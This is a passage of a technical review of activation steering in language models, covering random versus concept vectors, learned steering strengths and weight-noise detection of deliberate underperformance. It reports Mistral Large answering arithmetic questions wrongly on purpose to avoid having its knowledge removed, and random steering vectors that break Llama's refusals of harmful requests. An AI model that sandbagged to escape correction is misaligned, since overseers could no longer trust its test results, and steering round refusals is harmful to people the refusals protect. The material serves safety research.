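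The steering experiment used a vector of length 1 derived from the weights of the probe at layer 27 of OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. The experiment added or subtracted multiples of this vector at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model wrote. The strength k is measured in standard deviations of the training activations along the probe direction, so k = 16 means a vector of length 27. The control was a single vector drawn from a normal distribution, with its component along the probe direction removed and its length matched. Each condition had 100 stories.

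The table gives the percentage-point change in the average share of social events relative to unsteered stories. The values in the last column for k below 16 come from subtracting the published comparisons from one another.

| k | Toward social events | Away from social events | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.4 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| 2 | +1.6 | −2.4 | −1.9 |
| 4 | +5.9 | −5.6 | −2.8 |
| 8 | +3.6 | −13.7 | −3.1 |
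| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

At k = 16, the random vector alone lowered the share by 6.6 points (95% interval −11.2 to −1.9). Relative to the random vector, steering toward social events with the probe direction raised the share by 23.7 points, and steering away lowered it by 17.8. The direction clearly had an effect that this random vector did not. Compared with unsteered stories, however, steering away had the larger effect.

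Which baseline is better depends on why the random vector lowered the share. Perhaps any large push makes OLMo write fewer social events. If so, comparing with the random vector removes this general side effect, and +23.7 and −17.8 are the better estimates. Or perhaps this vector happened to point slightly against whatever produces social events, and another random vector would have raised the share. Then the comparison only adds error from the choice of random vector to both estimates.

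Adding the negative of the random vector would have helped tell these cases apart. An accidental effect of the form α(g·v) changes sign with the vector, so the negative should raise the share by about as much as the original lowered it. A general side effect should lower the share with either vector.

The 100 stories narrow the uncertainty about this one vector but provide no information about how much random vectors differ. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a single random direction is a limited control. If a concept vector were no better than a random one, it would have a larger effect than all n random vectors with probability 1/(n + 1). One random vector therefore cannot give a p-value below 0.5, and reaching 0.05 takes 19.

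### Random vectors and refusal

Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* traced this behaviour to one direction, the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Deleting that direction stopped models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse even harmless requests. A random vector is nearly at right angles to this direction, so one might expect that adding it would not change refusal.

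*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) found that adding a random vector can make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The experiment used JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories, all of which Llama-3.1-8B refused without steering. The researchers drew 1,000 directions uniformly from the unit sphere, scaled each to 0.75 times the average activation norm, and added it at the middle layer to the tokens of both the request and the answer. Over all vectors and requests, the model complied 4.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B complied 3.8% of the time with a scale of 0.5.

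Steering at a strength of 0.75 reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, by less than 1%. A user who checked only a benchmark like MMLU would not notice that refusal had changed. In GPT-2 small, a push of the same size would stay just inside the plateau.

Another language model, Qwen3-8B, judged the answers and counted incoherent ones as safe. People then reviewed 100 answers that it had judged harmful and agreed on 94. If that proportion holds throughout, the true rate for Llama is at least about 4.3%. The rate varied by subject, from 13% for requests about fraud to 0.1% for requests that would cause economic harm.

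Korznikov and colleagues ran the same test with 1,000 directions from an SAE. These also produced compliance 4.6% of the time, even though the most effective ones were labeled with harmless concepts such as modal verbs, lists of options and brand identity. A vector with a harmless label was thus about as likely to weaken refusal as a random one.

The two 4.6% figures are not directly comparable, because the SAE directions were added at layer 19 and the random ones at the middle layer, and random vectors had much less effect in late layers. In a smaller test on a single request, with the same layer and strength for both, the figure for SAE directions was 1 to 4 points higher.

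The paper also contradicts itself. Its text gives 4.6% for both kinds of vector, but a caption gives a range of 4.5% to 5.6%. The text counts 353 SAE directions that broke the refusal of at least five requests, while a caption counts 668. The count for random vectors was 387, so the two kinds look similar if 353 is right, but SAE directions look considerably more effective at breaking refusals if 668 is. The lower figure fits the average better. If 668 directions had each broken the refusal of at least five requests, they could have averaged at most 6.7 requests, which seems low given that the most effective direction broke 35.

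These counts also show that some directions weaken refusal far more than others. If every vector had the same chance of breaking a given refusal, and only the requests differed in difficulty, an average of 4.6 successes per 100 requests would leave at most about 1% of vectors (e^−4.6) with no successes. But 183 of the 1,000 SAE directions had none. A direction's label, however, gives little indication of its effect on refusal.

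### Interference or overlap

Korznikov and colleagues think that steering disrupts the process by which the model arrives at a refusal, rather than simply cancelling the refusal direction. Random vectors had their greatest effect in the early and middle layers, where, on this account, the model is still working out whether to refuse. The researchers also compared the 30 most harmful SAE directions with the refusal direction and found an average cosine of 0.027. Among the seven most harmful, four cosines were positive and three negative, ranging from −0.022 to 0.024. If these vectors worked by opposing the refusal direction, their cosines should all have the same sign.

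In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with concept vectors. They used contrastive activation addition to build vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and added them to six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The requests again came from JailbreakBench, and each model received them with and without a simple prompt template that weakens refusal. With the template, some vectors raised the rate of harmful answers by up to 57 percentage points, and others lowered it by up to 50.

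A trait's meaning did not predict its vector's effect very well. Sycophancy and openness generally raised the rate, as one might guess, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems lowered it. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction was a much better predictor. Under one template, it explained at least 85% of the variance in the vectors' effects in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. Each fit seems to rest on only about nine vectors, judging by the correlation and p-value reported for Qwen2.5-3B.

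The cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction helps predict how much harm steering does, but the overlap it measures causes only a small part of that harm. Li and colleagues subtracted from each steering vector its component along the refusal direction and steered again. The average change in harmful answers shrank by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest.

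They suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, only one of which they removed, and that later layers may rebuild the refusal component from what remains. Both suggestions bring their account closer to interference. The cosine may also be partly a proxy for something else. The vectors all came from multiple-choice questions in the same format, so they may share components that cause some of the damage and vary with the cosine.

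The two studies tested different ranges of overlap with the refusal direction, which may explain much of their disagreement. Vectors computed from a model's own activations can have a sizeable component along that direction, and this component very likely has some effect. Random vectors have almost no component along it. At a strength of 0.75 in Llama-3.1-8B, a typical random vector moves the activation by only about 0.012 times the activation's norm along any given direction.

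A small overlap may still matter. In Li and colleagues' fit for Qwen2.5-7B, a change of 0.1 in the cosine goes with a change of about 12.5 points in harmful answers per unit of steering strength. A random direction in that model typically has a cosine of about 0.017, which would correspond to 2 points. This extrapolation is crude, since their vectors had different lengths and the fit comes from prompts with the template. But 2 points is of the same order as the 3.8% that Korznikov and colleagues measured in the same model, so a near-zero cosine alone does not rule out overlap as a partial cause.

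A more direct test would use the 1,000 random vectors. If overlap matters, those that point slightly against refusal should break more refusals than those that point slightly toward it. The 30 SAE directions cannot show this, because Korznikov and colleagues selected all of them for being harmful and did not compare them with harmless ones.

Current evidence favours interference as the main explanation for the effect of random vectors. The signs of the cosines are mixed, and Li and colleagues found that most of the effect remained after they removed the overlap. For concept vectors, the overlap is still worth checking before use, because the check takes little compute and can serve as a warning sign.

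The experiment may also make random vectors look more one-sided than they are. Llama-3.1-8B started from 0% compliance, so a vector that strengthened refusal could not lower the rate. Its effect would show up only as refusals of requests that the model should have answered. Li and colleagues did test harmless requests, and Qwen models refused more of them with a vector that had a positive cosine and fewer with one that had a negative cosine.

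### Breaking a refusal and producing one

A random vector that leads a chat model to write a long, specific harmful answer need not contain any information about that answer. The model may already have been able to write it, which is a simpler explanation than the vector adding a complicated behaviour. A chat model learns to answer requests in general, and its safety training teaches it to make an exception for harmful ones. If adding the vector disrupts that exception and leaves the rest intact, the model answers the harmful request as it would any other.

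This explanation also implies an upper limit on the vector's strength, because the rest of the model has to keep working. In Falcon3-7B, compliance with one test request peaked at 3% at a strength of 0.75 and declined at higher strengths, as the answers turned into nonsense that the judge counted as safe. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated higher strengths, and its compliance with the same request reached 18% at 2, the highest strength tested.

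*AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that adding the refusal direction made models refuse all the malicious prompts in most of its tests. A random vector breaks a refusal in roughly one attempt in twenty, but these experiments give no evidence that it can produce refusals as reliably as the refusal direction does. Random vectors can sometimes produce simpler behaviours, as they did in Hsu and colleagues' experiments even at a fixed strength.

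Concept vectors are also better than random ones at disrupting a model's behavior. Deleting the refusal direction prevents refusals far more reliably than adding a random vector does. Someone can disrupt refusal with a random vector without knowing how the model refuses, but most random vectors fail on most requests.

A meaningful vector can do more general damage than a random one of the same length. Jung and colleagues ran a pilot on Gemma-4-31B, where the probe predicted social events even better than in OLMo. At k = 16, all 30 stories in each direction degenerated and contained no recognisable events, while the random vector of the same length spoiled none. A story without events counts as having no social events, so the push away from them lowered the score by 23.7 points, almost exactly the drop that successful steering produced in OLMo. Only the push toward social events exposed the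 failure, because it lowered the score by the same amount instead of raising it.

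## Learning how strongly to push along an arbitrary direction

A fixed vector pushes every token the same way, even where steering isn't needed. Contextual Linear Activation Steering (CLAS) keeps the direction fixed but recomputes the steering strength at every token and every layer. Hsu and colleagues designed it for concept vectors but found that it also made random directions useful. Some of those directions produced behaviours that random vectors of fixed strength almost never produce.

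### A strength for every token

At each layer, CLAS replaces the activation h by

h + (c·[h, 1])v.

Here v is the unit-length steering direction, and [h, 1] is the activation h with a 1 appended. Training changes only c, which Hsu and colleagues call the sensing vector. The steering strength is c·[h, 1], which can be large, near zero or negative depending on h. If every entry of c except the last is zero, the strength does not depend on h, and the method reduces to adding a fixed vector at each layer.

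Training starts with c at zero, so the model initially behaves as usual. Each task has ten prompts that do not ask for the target behaviour, paired with answers that show it. For example, one task pairs programming problems that name no language with answers in C++. Training adjusts c at all layers together to make these answers more likely, while the directions and the model's weights stay frozen. It updates c at most eight times, using all ten pairs each time. Another ten pairs are used to choose the stopping point.

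Hsu and colleagues found each concept direction by fitting a nonlinear classifier to the activations of up to 200 labelled prompts per task and taking the direction along which its predictions changed most. Random directions require no labels. To choose a fixed steering strength, they tried 20 values and kept the one whose outputs scored best.

### Average results on eleven tasks

The table gives average success rates in per cent, with 50 test prompts per task. The random directions are isotropic. The first row is the average of the unsteered models' published scores on the individual tasks.

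| Direction and strength | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.8 | 20.4 | 19.0 | 22.4 |
| Random, fixed | 32.0 | 22.9 | 24.7 | 35.6 |
| Concept, fixed | 65.1 | 51.3 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| Random, learned | 72.4 | 46.5 | 63.1 | 65.6 |
| Concept, learned | 86.5 | 58.9 | 83.6 | 88.0 |

In every model, learning the strength helped random directions more (24 to 40 points) than concept directions (8 to 21 points). In Qwen2.5-7B, a random direction with learned strengths beat a concept direction with a fixed strength, but in all three Llama models the concept direction stayed 5 to 11 points ahead.

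That comparison also changes how the strength is chosen. The fixed strength was chosen by scoring the model's finished outputs, while CLAS only learned to imitate ten example answers. When Hsu and colleagues trained a fixed strength for each layer by imitation as well, concept directions averaged 54.3%, 36.1%, 54.0% and 50.8% in the four models. Random directions with strengths learned by CLAS beat all four figures. The second comparison better isolates the benefit of a strength that varies with the text, while the first is closer to the choice a practitioner would face.

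The fixed random vectors may also have been too short to have much effect. The search over fixed strengths stopped at 4 for Qwen and 1 for Llama, while learned strengths have no such limit. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) reports median activation norms of 66 to 100 in Qwen2.5 models and about 12 in two Llama models. The fixed vectors were therefore at most about 6% to 9% of the norm at any one layer, although they were added at every layer. The random vectors that broke refusals in the previous section were 50% to 75% of the norm, at a single layer.

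The kind of arbitrary direction made little difference. Vectors of random +1s and −1s averaged between 48.8% and 71.3% with learned strengths. Pushing along the first coordinate of the activation, which changes one number per layer, averaged between 47.8% and 67.2%.

Random directions also did well against methods that learn the direction. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a small trainable matrix to a model's weights, and ReFT makes a similar trainable change to its activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA averaged 71.7% and ReFT 69.8%, slightly below the 72.4% for a random direction. But both failed almost completely on the task of answering harmful requests, where the training answers contained only the opening of a reply. Over the other ten tasks, LoRA averaged 78.8% and ReFT 76.8%.

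### Which behaviours a random direction can produce

The results split sharply by task, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the gain over the unsteered model in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

| Target behaviour | Concept, learned | Random, learned | Random, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer once when told to repeat the answer | 88.8 | 90.3 | 31.5 |
| Write C++ | 62.3 | 62.3 | 1.3 |
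| Answer correctly when told to answer wrongly | 57.0 | 55.5 | 8.0 |
| Reason step by step when told to give only the answer | 52.0 | 50.0 | −2.0 |
| Translate into Chinese and French | 47.3 | 55.8 | 1.8 |
| Refuse toxic requests | 33.5 | 31.5 | 6.3 |
| Rewrite a negative review positively | 76.5 | 36.5 | 4.3 |
| Answer harmful requests | 71.5 | 26.8 | 11.3 |
| Use rare words when told to use simple ones | 70.3 | 7.0 | 0.3 |
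| Summarise a post in the first person | 33.0 | 5.8 | −3.8 |
| Follow instructions without the chat format | 22.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Random directions were competitive on the first six tasks. Three of these only require the model to ignore an instruction, such as "repeat the answer", so disrupting the model in the right place might be enough. The fixed random vectors fit this pattern too, since their three largest gains came from ignoring the request to repeat, answering harmful requests and ignoring the request to answer wrongly.

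Disruption cannot explain the C++ and translation results. Unsteered models scored at most 1% on the C++ task, and there are many ways to solve a programming problem without writing C++. A random direction with learned strengths therefore produced a specific behaviour, and did so as well as the concept direction. In translation, one very poor result, 8% in Llama-3.2-1B, lowers the concept direction's average and exaggerates the random direction's lead.

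The split may exist because some behaviours depend on only a few decisions. Once a model has written the first line of a C++ program, it will probably continue in C++ without further steering, but using rare vocabulary requires unusual word choices throughout. This is at best part of the explanation, because rewriting a review positively also requires changes throughout, and random directions partly worked for that.

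### Effects on other tasks

Hsu and colleagues measured side effects by steering models toward one behaviour and giving them prompts that explicitly asked for each of the eleven behaviours. Steering toward step-by-step reasoning along a random direction lowered the average score by 11 to 13 points, depending on the model. Steering along the concept direction changed the score by between +1 and −7 points.

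The results for the other two targets were mixed. When the target was refusing toxic requests, random directions did less damage than concept directions in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, but more in the two smaller Llama models. When the target was answering harmful requests, random directions did more damage in three of the four models, with losses of 13 to 33 points, even though they were much less effective at producing the behaviour.

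### Why a poor direction can be enough

The first-order formula explains much of this. Let g_t be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation at token t. A small push α_t v changes the loss by about α_t(g_t·v). With the same strength α at every token, the total change is

α Σ_t (g_t·v).

For a random v, the terms have mixed signs and largely cancel. The push helps with some tokens and hurts with others. If the strength can vary, setting α_t = −η(g_t·v) for some small positive η changes the loss by

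−η Σ_t (g_t·v)².

Now no term is positive. Reversing the push wherever it would hurt turns an arbitrary direction into a useful one.

CLAS cannot choose each α_t freely, because it has to compute the strength from the activation. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to c is

Σ_t (g_t·v)[h_t, 1],

which is rarely zero for a random v. Suppose training took one step of ordinary gradient descent from c = 0. On a new token with activation h, the strength would then be

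−η Σ_t (g_t·v)(h_t·h + 1).

Each training token contributes the sign of the push that would have lowered its own loss, weighted by how similar its activation is to the new token's. The learned strengths can therefore work on new prompts if tokens with similar activations need similar pushes.

The 1/√d rule still applies to a random direction, so in Qwen2.5-7B a push along one must be about 60 times as long as a push along the best direction to have the same effect. Training can reach that length by increasing c. Hsu and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a small g_t·v hardly slows learning. But the longer push also has components along everything else the model represents, which may be why random directions often did more damage to other tasks.

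CLAS trains 32 × 4,097 = 131,104 parameters in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 32 for a fixed strength at each layer. A random v contains no information about the task, since the experimenter draws it beforehand. Everything the method learns is in c, which determines when to push, how hard and with which sign.

Other experiments with concept vectors also show that the strengths matter a lot. Hsu and colleagues asked models to return a document in three fields and trained CLAS to make the first version negative and the second positive, while keeping the third an exact copy. With a single sentiment direction per layer, the learned strengths worked in all four models, and no fixed strength did. But varying the strength is not enough by itself. DSAS, an earlier method, uses a classifier to decide when to steer but searches for one overall strength, and it did about as well as a fixed strength.

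Gurgurov and colleagues tested learned strengths in nine models, using difference-of-means vectors for languages and behaviours. The learned strengths beat constant ones by 1.3 to 21.9 points on single attributes, and the largest pushes were concentrated at particular tokens and layers. When the researchers combined a language with a behaviour, the same directions scored 49.6% with constant strengths, 64.8% with strengths learned separately and 82.5% with strengths learned together. Badly chosen strengths can thus make a good direction fail, which helps explain how a poor direction can work with well-chosen strengths.

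### Earlier work on random subspaces

CLAS with a random direction resembles an older idea in fine-tuning. LoRA adds a product BA to a weight matrix, where A reads the input and B writes the output. In CLAS, c corresponds to A and v to B, so using a random v is like freezing B at random values and training only A.

*Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues, 2024) compared freezing each of LoRA's two matrices, A and B, while fine-tuning RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters) on seven language tasks. Training both matrices gave an average score of 87.2, freezing a random A gave 87.4, and freezing a random B with orthonormal columns gave 85.1. With a frozen B drawn from LoRA's usual uniform distribution, the average was only 64.4.

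Their explanation is that inputs often contain redundant information, so A can discard some of it harmlessly, while a frozen B restricts which outputs the layer can produce. For linear regression, they show that a frozen random B with r columns captures on average only r/d of the desired change in a d-dimensional output, measured in squared length. That is about 0.02% when r = 1 and d = 4,096. But a language model only has to predict suitable tokens, not match every coordinate of a target output, and its later layers can transform the push. The linear result therefore explains why a random direction is worse than a learned one, but greatly overestimates the difference.

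The more general idea dates from *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018). Instead of training all D parameters θ of a network, one trains a short vector z and sets

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ is the starting point and P is a fixed random matrix. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest length of z that reaches, by the usual criterion, 90% of the performance of ordinary training. It can be far smaller than D because a network has many good solutions. If they form a flat set with D − s dimensions, a random subspace of s dimensions will almost always meet it.

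Meaningful subspaces are nevertheless more efficient than random ones. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) built its subspace from the trajectory of ordinary training and needed about a tenth as many dimensions as random subspaces. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) found that deleting a network's weakest weights and retraining the rest often reached a low loss with fewer parameters than training in a random subspace did. It also notes that the measured dimension depends on the optimiser and on how much error one tolerates.

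Recent adapters for language models take the same idea further. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) describes an adapter called VeRA, which shares frozen random matrices across all layers and trains only vectors that rescale them. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 numbers that set the weights of fixed random matrices. Training these numbers with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%, while supervised training on example solutions reached only 83%. They argue that a reward conveys only a few relevant bits, while supervised training also pushes the model to store irrelevant details of the examples.

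Training the 13 numbers probably taught the model little new mathematics. Another table in the same paper, with a baseline from earlier work, gives the untrained model 88.2% on GSM8K, so part of the 15-point gain may come from the prompt or the answer format. The combined results from six mathematics tests are stronger evidence. Training 13 numbers raised the average score on those tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion parameters. The method also benefited from the model's existing structure, because the random matrices acted within the strongest directions of its weight matrices. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies the same adapter to a robot, training up to a few hundred numbers to change how high it carries objects.

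### Reading a concept from the direction

A concept vector can also be used to detect whether its concept is present, and on average it does this much better than a random vector. Hsu and colleagues tested this by computing the vector's product with the activation, h·v, at the last token of each prompt and fitting a simple classifier to that one number. Guessing would score about 50%. In Qwen2.5-7B, concept directions averaged 96.1% over all tasks and layers, while isotropic random directions averaged 66.4%. At the best layer for each task, however, the random directions reached 92.4%.

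Both random scores have a simple explanation. Suppose the average activations of the two classes are a distance Δ apart, and a typical activation lies a distance s from its class average. Along a random direction, the gap between the averages is about Δ|z|/√d, where z is a draw from a standard normal distribution, and the spread within each class is about s/√d. The factor √d cancels, so a high dimension does not make the classes harder to separate in this way. If the projections are normally distributed, the average accuracy over random directions is

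1/2 + arctan(Δ/2s)/π.

An accuracy of 66.4% corresponds to a Δ of about 1.1 times s. A gap of that size is plausible because, in nine of the eleven tasks, the two classes contained the same questions in two prompt templates, such as one asking for simple words and one for complex words.

Choosing the best layer amounts to keeping the largest of many random draws. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and the largest of 28 independent values of |z| is typically about 2.25. At that value, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 90%, even though the direction is no more meaningful than the others. The same calculation comes close to the measured values for all four models, using only the average accuracy and the number of layers.

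| Model | Layers | Average accuracy | Predicted at best layer | Measured at best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 66.4% | 90% | 92.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 68.4% | 96% | 94.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 66.5% | 91% | 90.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 65.8% | 86% | 86.9% |

The calculation assumes independent draws and the same separation between classes in every task and layer, so the close match is partly coincidence. The lucky direction does separate the two templates and should work on new prompts of the same kind. But its accuracy is a poor guide to that of a typical random direction, and finding it requires labelled examples. In Qwen2.5-7B, choosing the layer improved the accuracy of concept directions by only about 3 points, because they were already accurate in almost every layer.

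Directions learned by fine-tuning were hardly more readable than random ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA's directions averaged 70.6% and ReFT's averaged 68.9%. The learned directions' average absolute cosine with the concept directions was between 0.01 and 0.05, depending on the task and model, which is not much more than chance. Very different directions can therefore produce similar behaviour, so success at steering is weak evidence that a direction represents the concept.

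These tests covered only the direction in which each method changes the activation. The vector that reads the activation, c in CLAS or A in LoRA, might be a better detector, since training shapes it to respond where a push is useful.

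## Injecting noise into activations and weights

CLAS learns how far to push along a random direction, whereas noise injection involves no learning. The experimenter controls only the size of the push and leaves its direction to chance. This mostly harms an ordinary model's performance, but it sometimes raises the score of a model that is underperforming on purpose, probably because the noise disrupts the underperformance more than the underlying ability.

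### What zero-mean noise does on average

Let f again be one number that the model computes from the activation h. Let e be a vector of d independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. To second order,

f(h + e) ≈ f(h) + g·e + ½eᵀHe,

where g is the gradient of f at h and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which records how f curves. Each entry of e is as likely to be negative as positive, so g·e averages to zero. In eᵀHe, the products of two different entries also average to zero, while each squared entry averages to σ². Therefore

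E[f(h + e)] ≈ f(h) + (σ²/2) tr(H),

where the trace tr(H) is the sum of the diagonal entries of H, or the total curvature of f over all d dimensions.

On average, then, noise has no first-order effect. It lowers f at a peak, where the trace is negative, and raises f in a dip. Noise can therefore move a model out of a fragile state, but an experimenter cannot use it to move the model into a chosen one. Changing σ changes the size of the average effect, while the curvature at h determines its sign. On an activation plateau the curvature is close to zero, so weak noise has almost no effect.

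A single draw of noise still has a first-order effect, typically of size σ‖g‖, where g is the gradient. Noise differs from a fixed random vector in how these effects add up across tokens. Suppose the gradient is the same at each of 100 tokens. A fixed vector with entries of standard deviation σ typically shifts the total by about 100σ‖g‖, because every token contributes the same amount. Noise redrawn at every token shifts it by only about 10σ‖g‖, because independent draws partly cancel.

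The average of ‖e‖² is dσ², so the noise vector e has a length of about σ√d. For σ = 0.1 and d = 4,096, the length is about 0.1 × 64 = 6.4, and it varies little between draws (the standard deviation is about 0.07). Noise of this length is about half as long as the activations that Gurgurov and colleagues measured in two Llama models, but less than a tenth as long as those in the Qwen2.5 models.

### Noise in the weights

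The main experiments on deliberate underperformance add noise to the weights rather than the activations. If a weight matrix W multiplies a vector x, adding a noise matrix N to W changes the output from Wx to Wx + Nx. When the entries of N are independent with standard deviation σ, each entry of Nx has standard deviation σ‖x‖.

The experimenter draws the weight noise N once and keeps it for a whole test, so two tokens with the same input x receive the same push. For two different inputs, the correlation between the pushes equals the cosine between the inputs. Weight noise therefore falls between a fixed vector, which is the same for every token, and activation noise, which is independent for each token.

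This also means the first-order effect may not cancel out across the questions in a test. A single draw of weight noise may help on most questions or hurt on most of them, so results depend heavily on the seed, the number that determines the random draw.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Some tests measure whether a model has dangerous abilities, so a developer, or the model itself, may have a reason to make it score badly. Researchers call this sandbagging. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) proposes detecting it by adding random noise to the model's weights. Noise should rarely do much to improve the score of a model that is already performing as well as it can, but in a sandbagging model it may disrupt the sandbagging before it damages the abilities being tested, which would raise the score.

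The researchers tested eight open models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters. They prompted most of them to answer incorrectly or to imitate a less intelligent model. Two were password-locked, which means they had been trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. For most models, the researchers raised the noise level σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, repeated this with five seeds and divided the best score by the score without noise. Above 0.01, the models became incoherent.

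The table gives a selection of these improvement ratios. ARC is a set of multiple-choice school science questions.

| Model | Test | Performing normally | Underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | WMDP | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Mistral-7B | WMDP | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Phi-3-medium | ARC | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ARC | 1.00 | 2.74 |
| Mistral-7B, password-locked | WMDP | 1.01 | 3.12 |
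| DeepSeek Math 7B, password-locked | GSM8K | 1.00 | 5.00 |

The underperforming model had the higher ratio in every combination that Tice and colleagues tested. A small decision tree given only the ratio identified sandbagging with 96% accuracy in models left out of its training data.

The ratio is a flawed measure, though. It cannot fall below 1, because the noise levels include zero, and choosing the best of several hundred results favors lucky ones. Luck affects the ratio more when the starting score is low, since a chance gain of 3 points is a 3% improvement on a score of 90% but a 30% improvement on a score of 10%.

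A more serious problem is that random guessing can also raise the ratio. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 implies that it scored below 10% without noise, although guessing would give about 25%. The model was evidently identifying the right answers and avoiding them. Noise that only made the model guess at random would still raise a score of 9% to about 25%, a ratio of 2.8. A high ratio on a multiple-choice test can therefore show that a model was avoiding correct answers without showing that noise restored its ability to give them.

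The results on GSM8K are more convincing, because a model is unlikely to guess the answer to a word problem. Tice and colleagues also tried up to 100 seeds for three underperforming models, one on GSM8K and two on MMLU. The best score kept rising as they tried more seeds, and the gains slowed only near the model's normal score. Choosing the best seed requires the correct answers, so the search adds information that the noise does not contain.

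A single seed was often enough to produce a suspicious ratio. On average, 82% of the time, the ratio from one seed exceeded the highest ratio for the same model performing normally. The rate was 96% on ARC but only 58% on GSM8K.

### Underperformance without an instruction

In the most realistic test, Mistral Large was asked to do its best on GSM8K questions, with no instruction to fail. A developer's note in the prompt said that a model scoring above 5% on arithmetic would not be deployed and would have its arithmetic knowledge removed. Mistral Large answered 66.6% of 30 questions correctly, and its written reasoning sometimes gave the threshold as a reason for answering wrongly. Two versions of the model with added noise answered all 30 correctly and did not mention the incentive.

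These perfect scores are unlikely to be due to luck. If each answer had an independent two-thirds chance of being right, a perfect score would occur about five times in a million. But the underperformance was already fragile, since Mistral Large performed normally without any noise when the researchers removed the prompt's remark that the answers were being monitored. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how noise would affect a more deeply rooted tendency to underperform.

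*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* describes an independent reproduction with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, 350 GSM8K questions, ten seeds and five noise levels. For some seeds, noise restored much of the accuracy the model lost when prompted to underperform. The model usually underperformed by skipping the reasoning and answering immediately, and its accuracy correlated strongly with how often it did so.

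This suggests why noise can work so well here. The model does not have to recover any mathematical ability if the noise just changes its first few words from a bare answer to the start of a calculation, because it then continues the calculation as usual.

With some seeds, a little noise made the underperforming model worse, and more of the same noise made it better. The expansion above allows for this. Adding a fixed noise pattern ε scaled by s changes f by about s(g·ε) + ½s²εᵀHε. If the first term is negative and the second positive, the score falls for small s and rises for larger s.

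### Later tests of noise as a detector

Later experiments found smaller and less reliable gains. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, used weight noise as a baseline for four models they had prompted to underperform. They tuned every method on 400 separate MMLU questions. The table gives per cent accuracy without and with noise, averaged over five trials.

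| Model | MMLU | WMDP | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 → 56.5 | 30.3 → 49.0 | 17.8 → 74.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5 → 40.7 | 14.5 → 24.7 | 6.5 → 30.3 |
| Mistral-24B | 24.3 → 33.0 | 24.8 → 33.1 | 16.5 → 45.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3 → 45.9 | 48.8 → 42.4 | 47.5 → 53.3 |

Noise clearly restored much of Qwen3-32B's ability. Llama-3.3-70B's WMDP score rose by 10 points, but only to the level expected from guessing, so the gain may not reflect restored ability. Llama's ARC score had a standard deviation of 30 points between trials, as large as its average. GPT-OSS-20B, which underperformed less to begin with, got worse on two of the three tests.

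Niyigaba and colleagues compared weight noise with a more meaningful intervention. They measured how strongly the outputs of different attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, varied together under an honest prompt and under a sandbagging prompt. They then switched off the small share of heads that lost the most connections to their usual group when the model was sandbagging. This raised Mistral-24B's MMLU score to 53.0%, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 22.4%. For Qwen3-32B, the scores were 64.8% and 27.1%. Weight noise did better than switching off random heads but worse than switching off the selected ones.

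Training narrowed the gap, as it did with CLAS. When the researchers trained a few parameters at each head on four correct examples, Mistral-24B reached 55.1% with random heads and 71.4% with selected heads.

Noise did much worse when the underperformance was trained into the weights. In two password-locked Mistral models, it gave scores of about 15.6%, whereas starting the model's reply with a phrase saying that the correct answer would follow gave 57.0% and 50.3%. In two models that had also been trained to have different internal representations when the password was absent, noise gave scores of practically zero. Tice and colleagues had succeeded with noise on both of their password-locked models, so the outcome may depend on how the developer builds the lock.

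*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested noise under more adversarial conditions. One team trained some models to underperform on certain tasks and others to behave oddly but perform normally, and a second team tried to tell them apart. After the game, the researchers added low-rank noise to the weights of the two underperforming models, both based on Llama-3.3-70B. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were underperforming and 1.038 on tasks where they were not.

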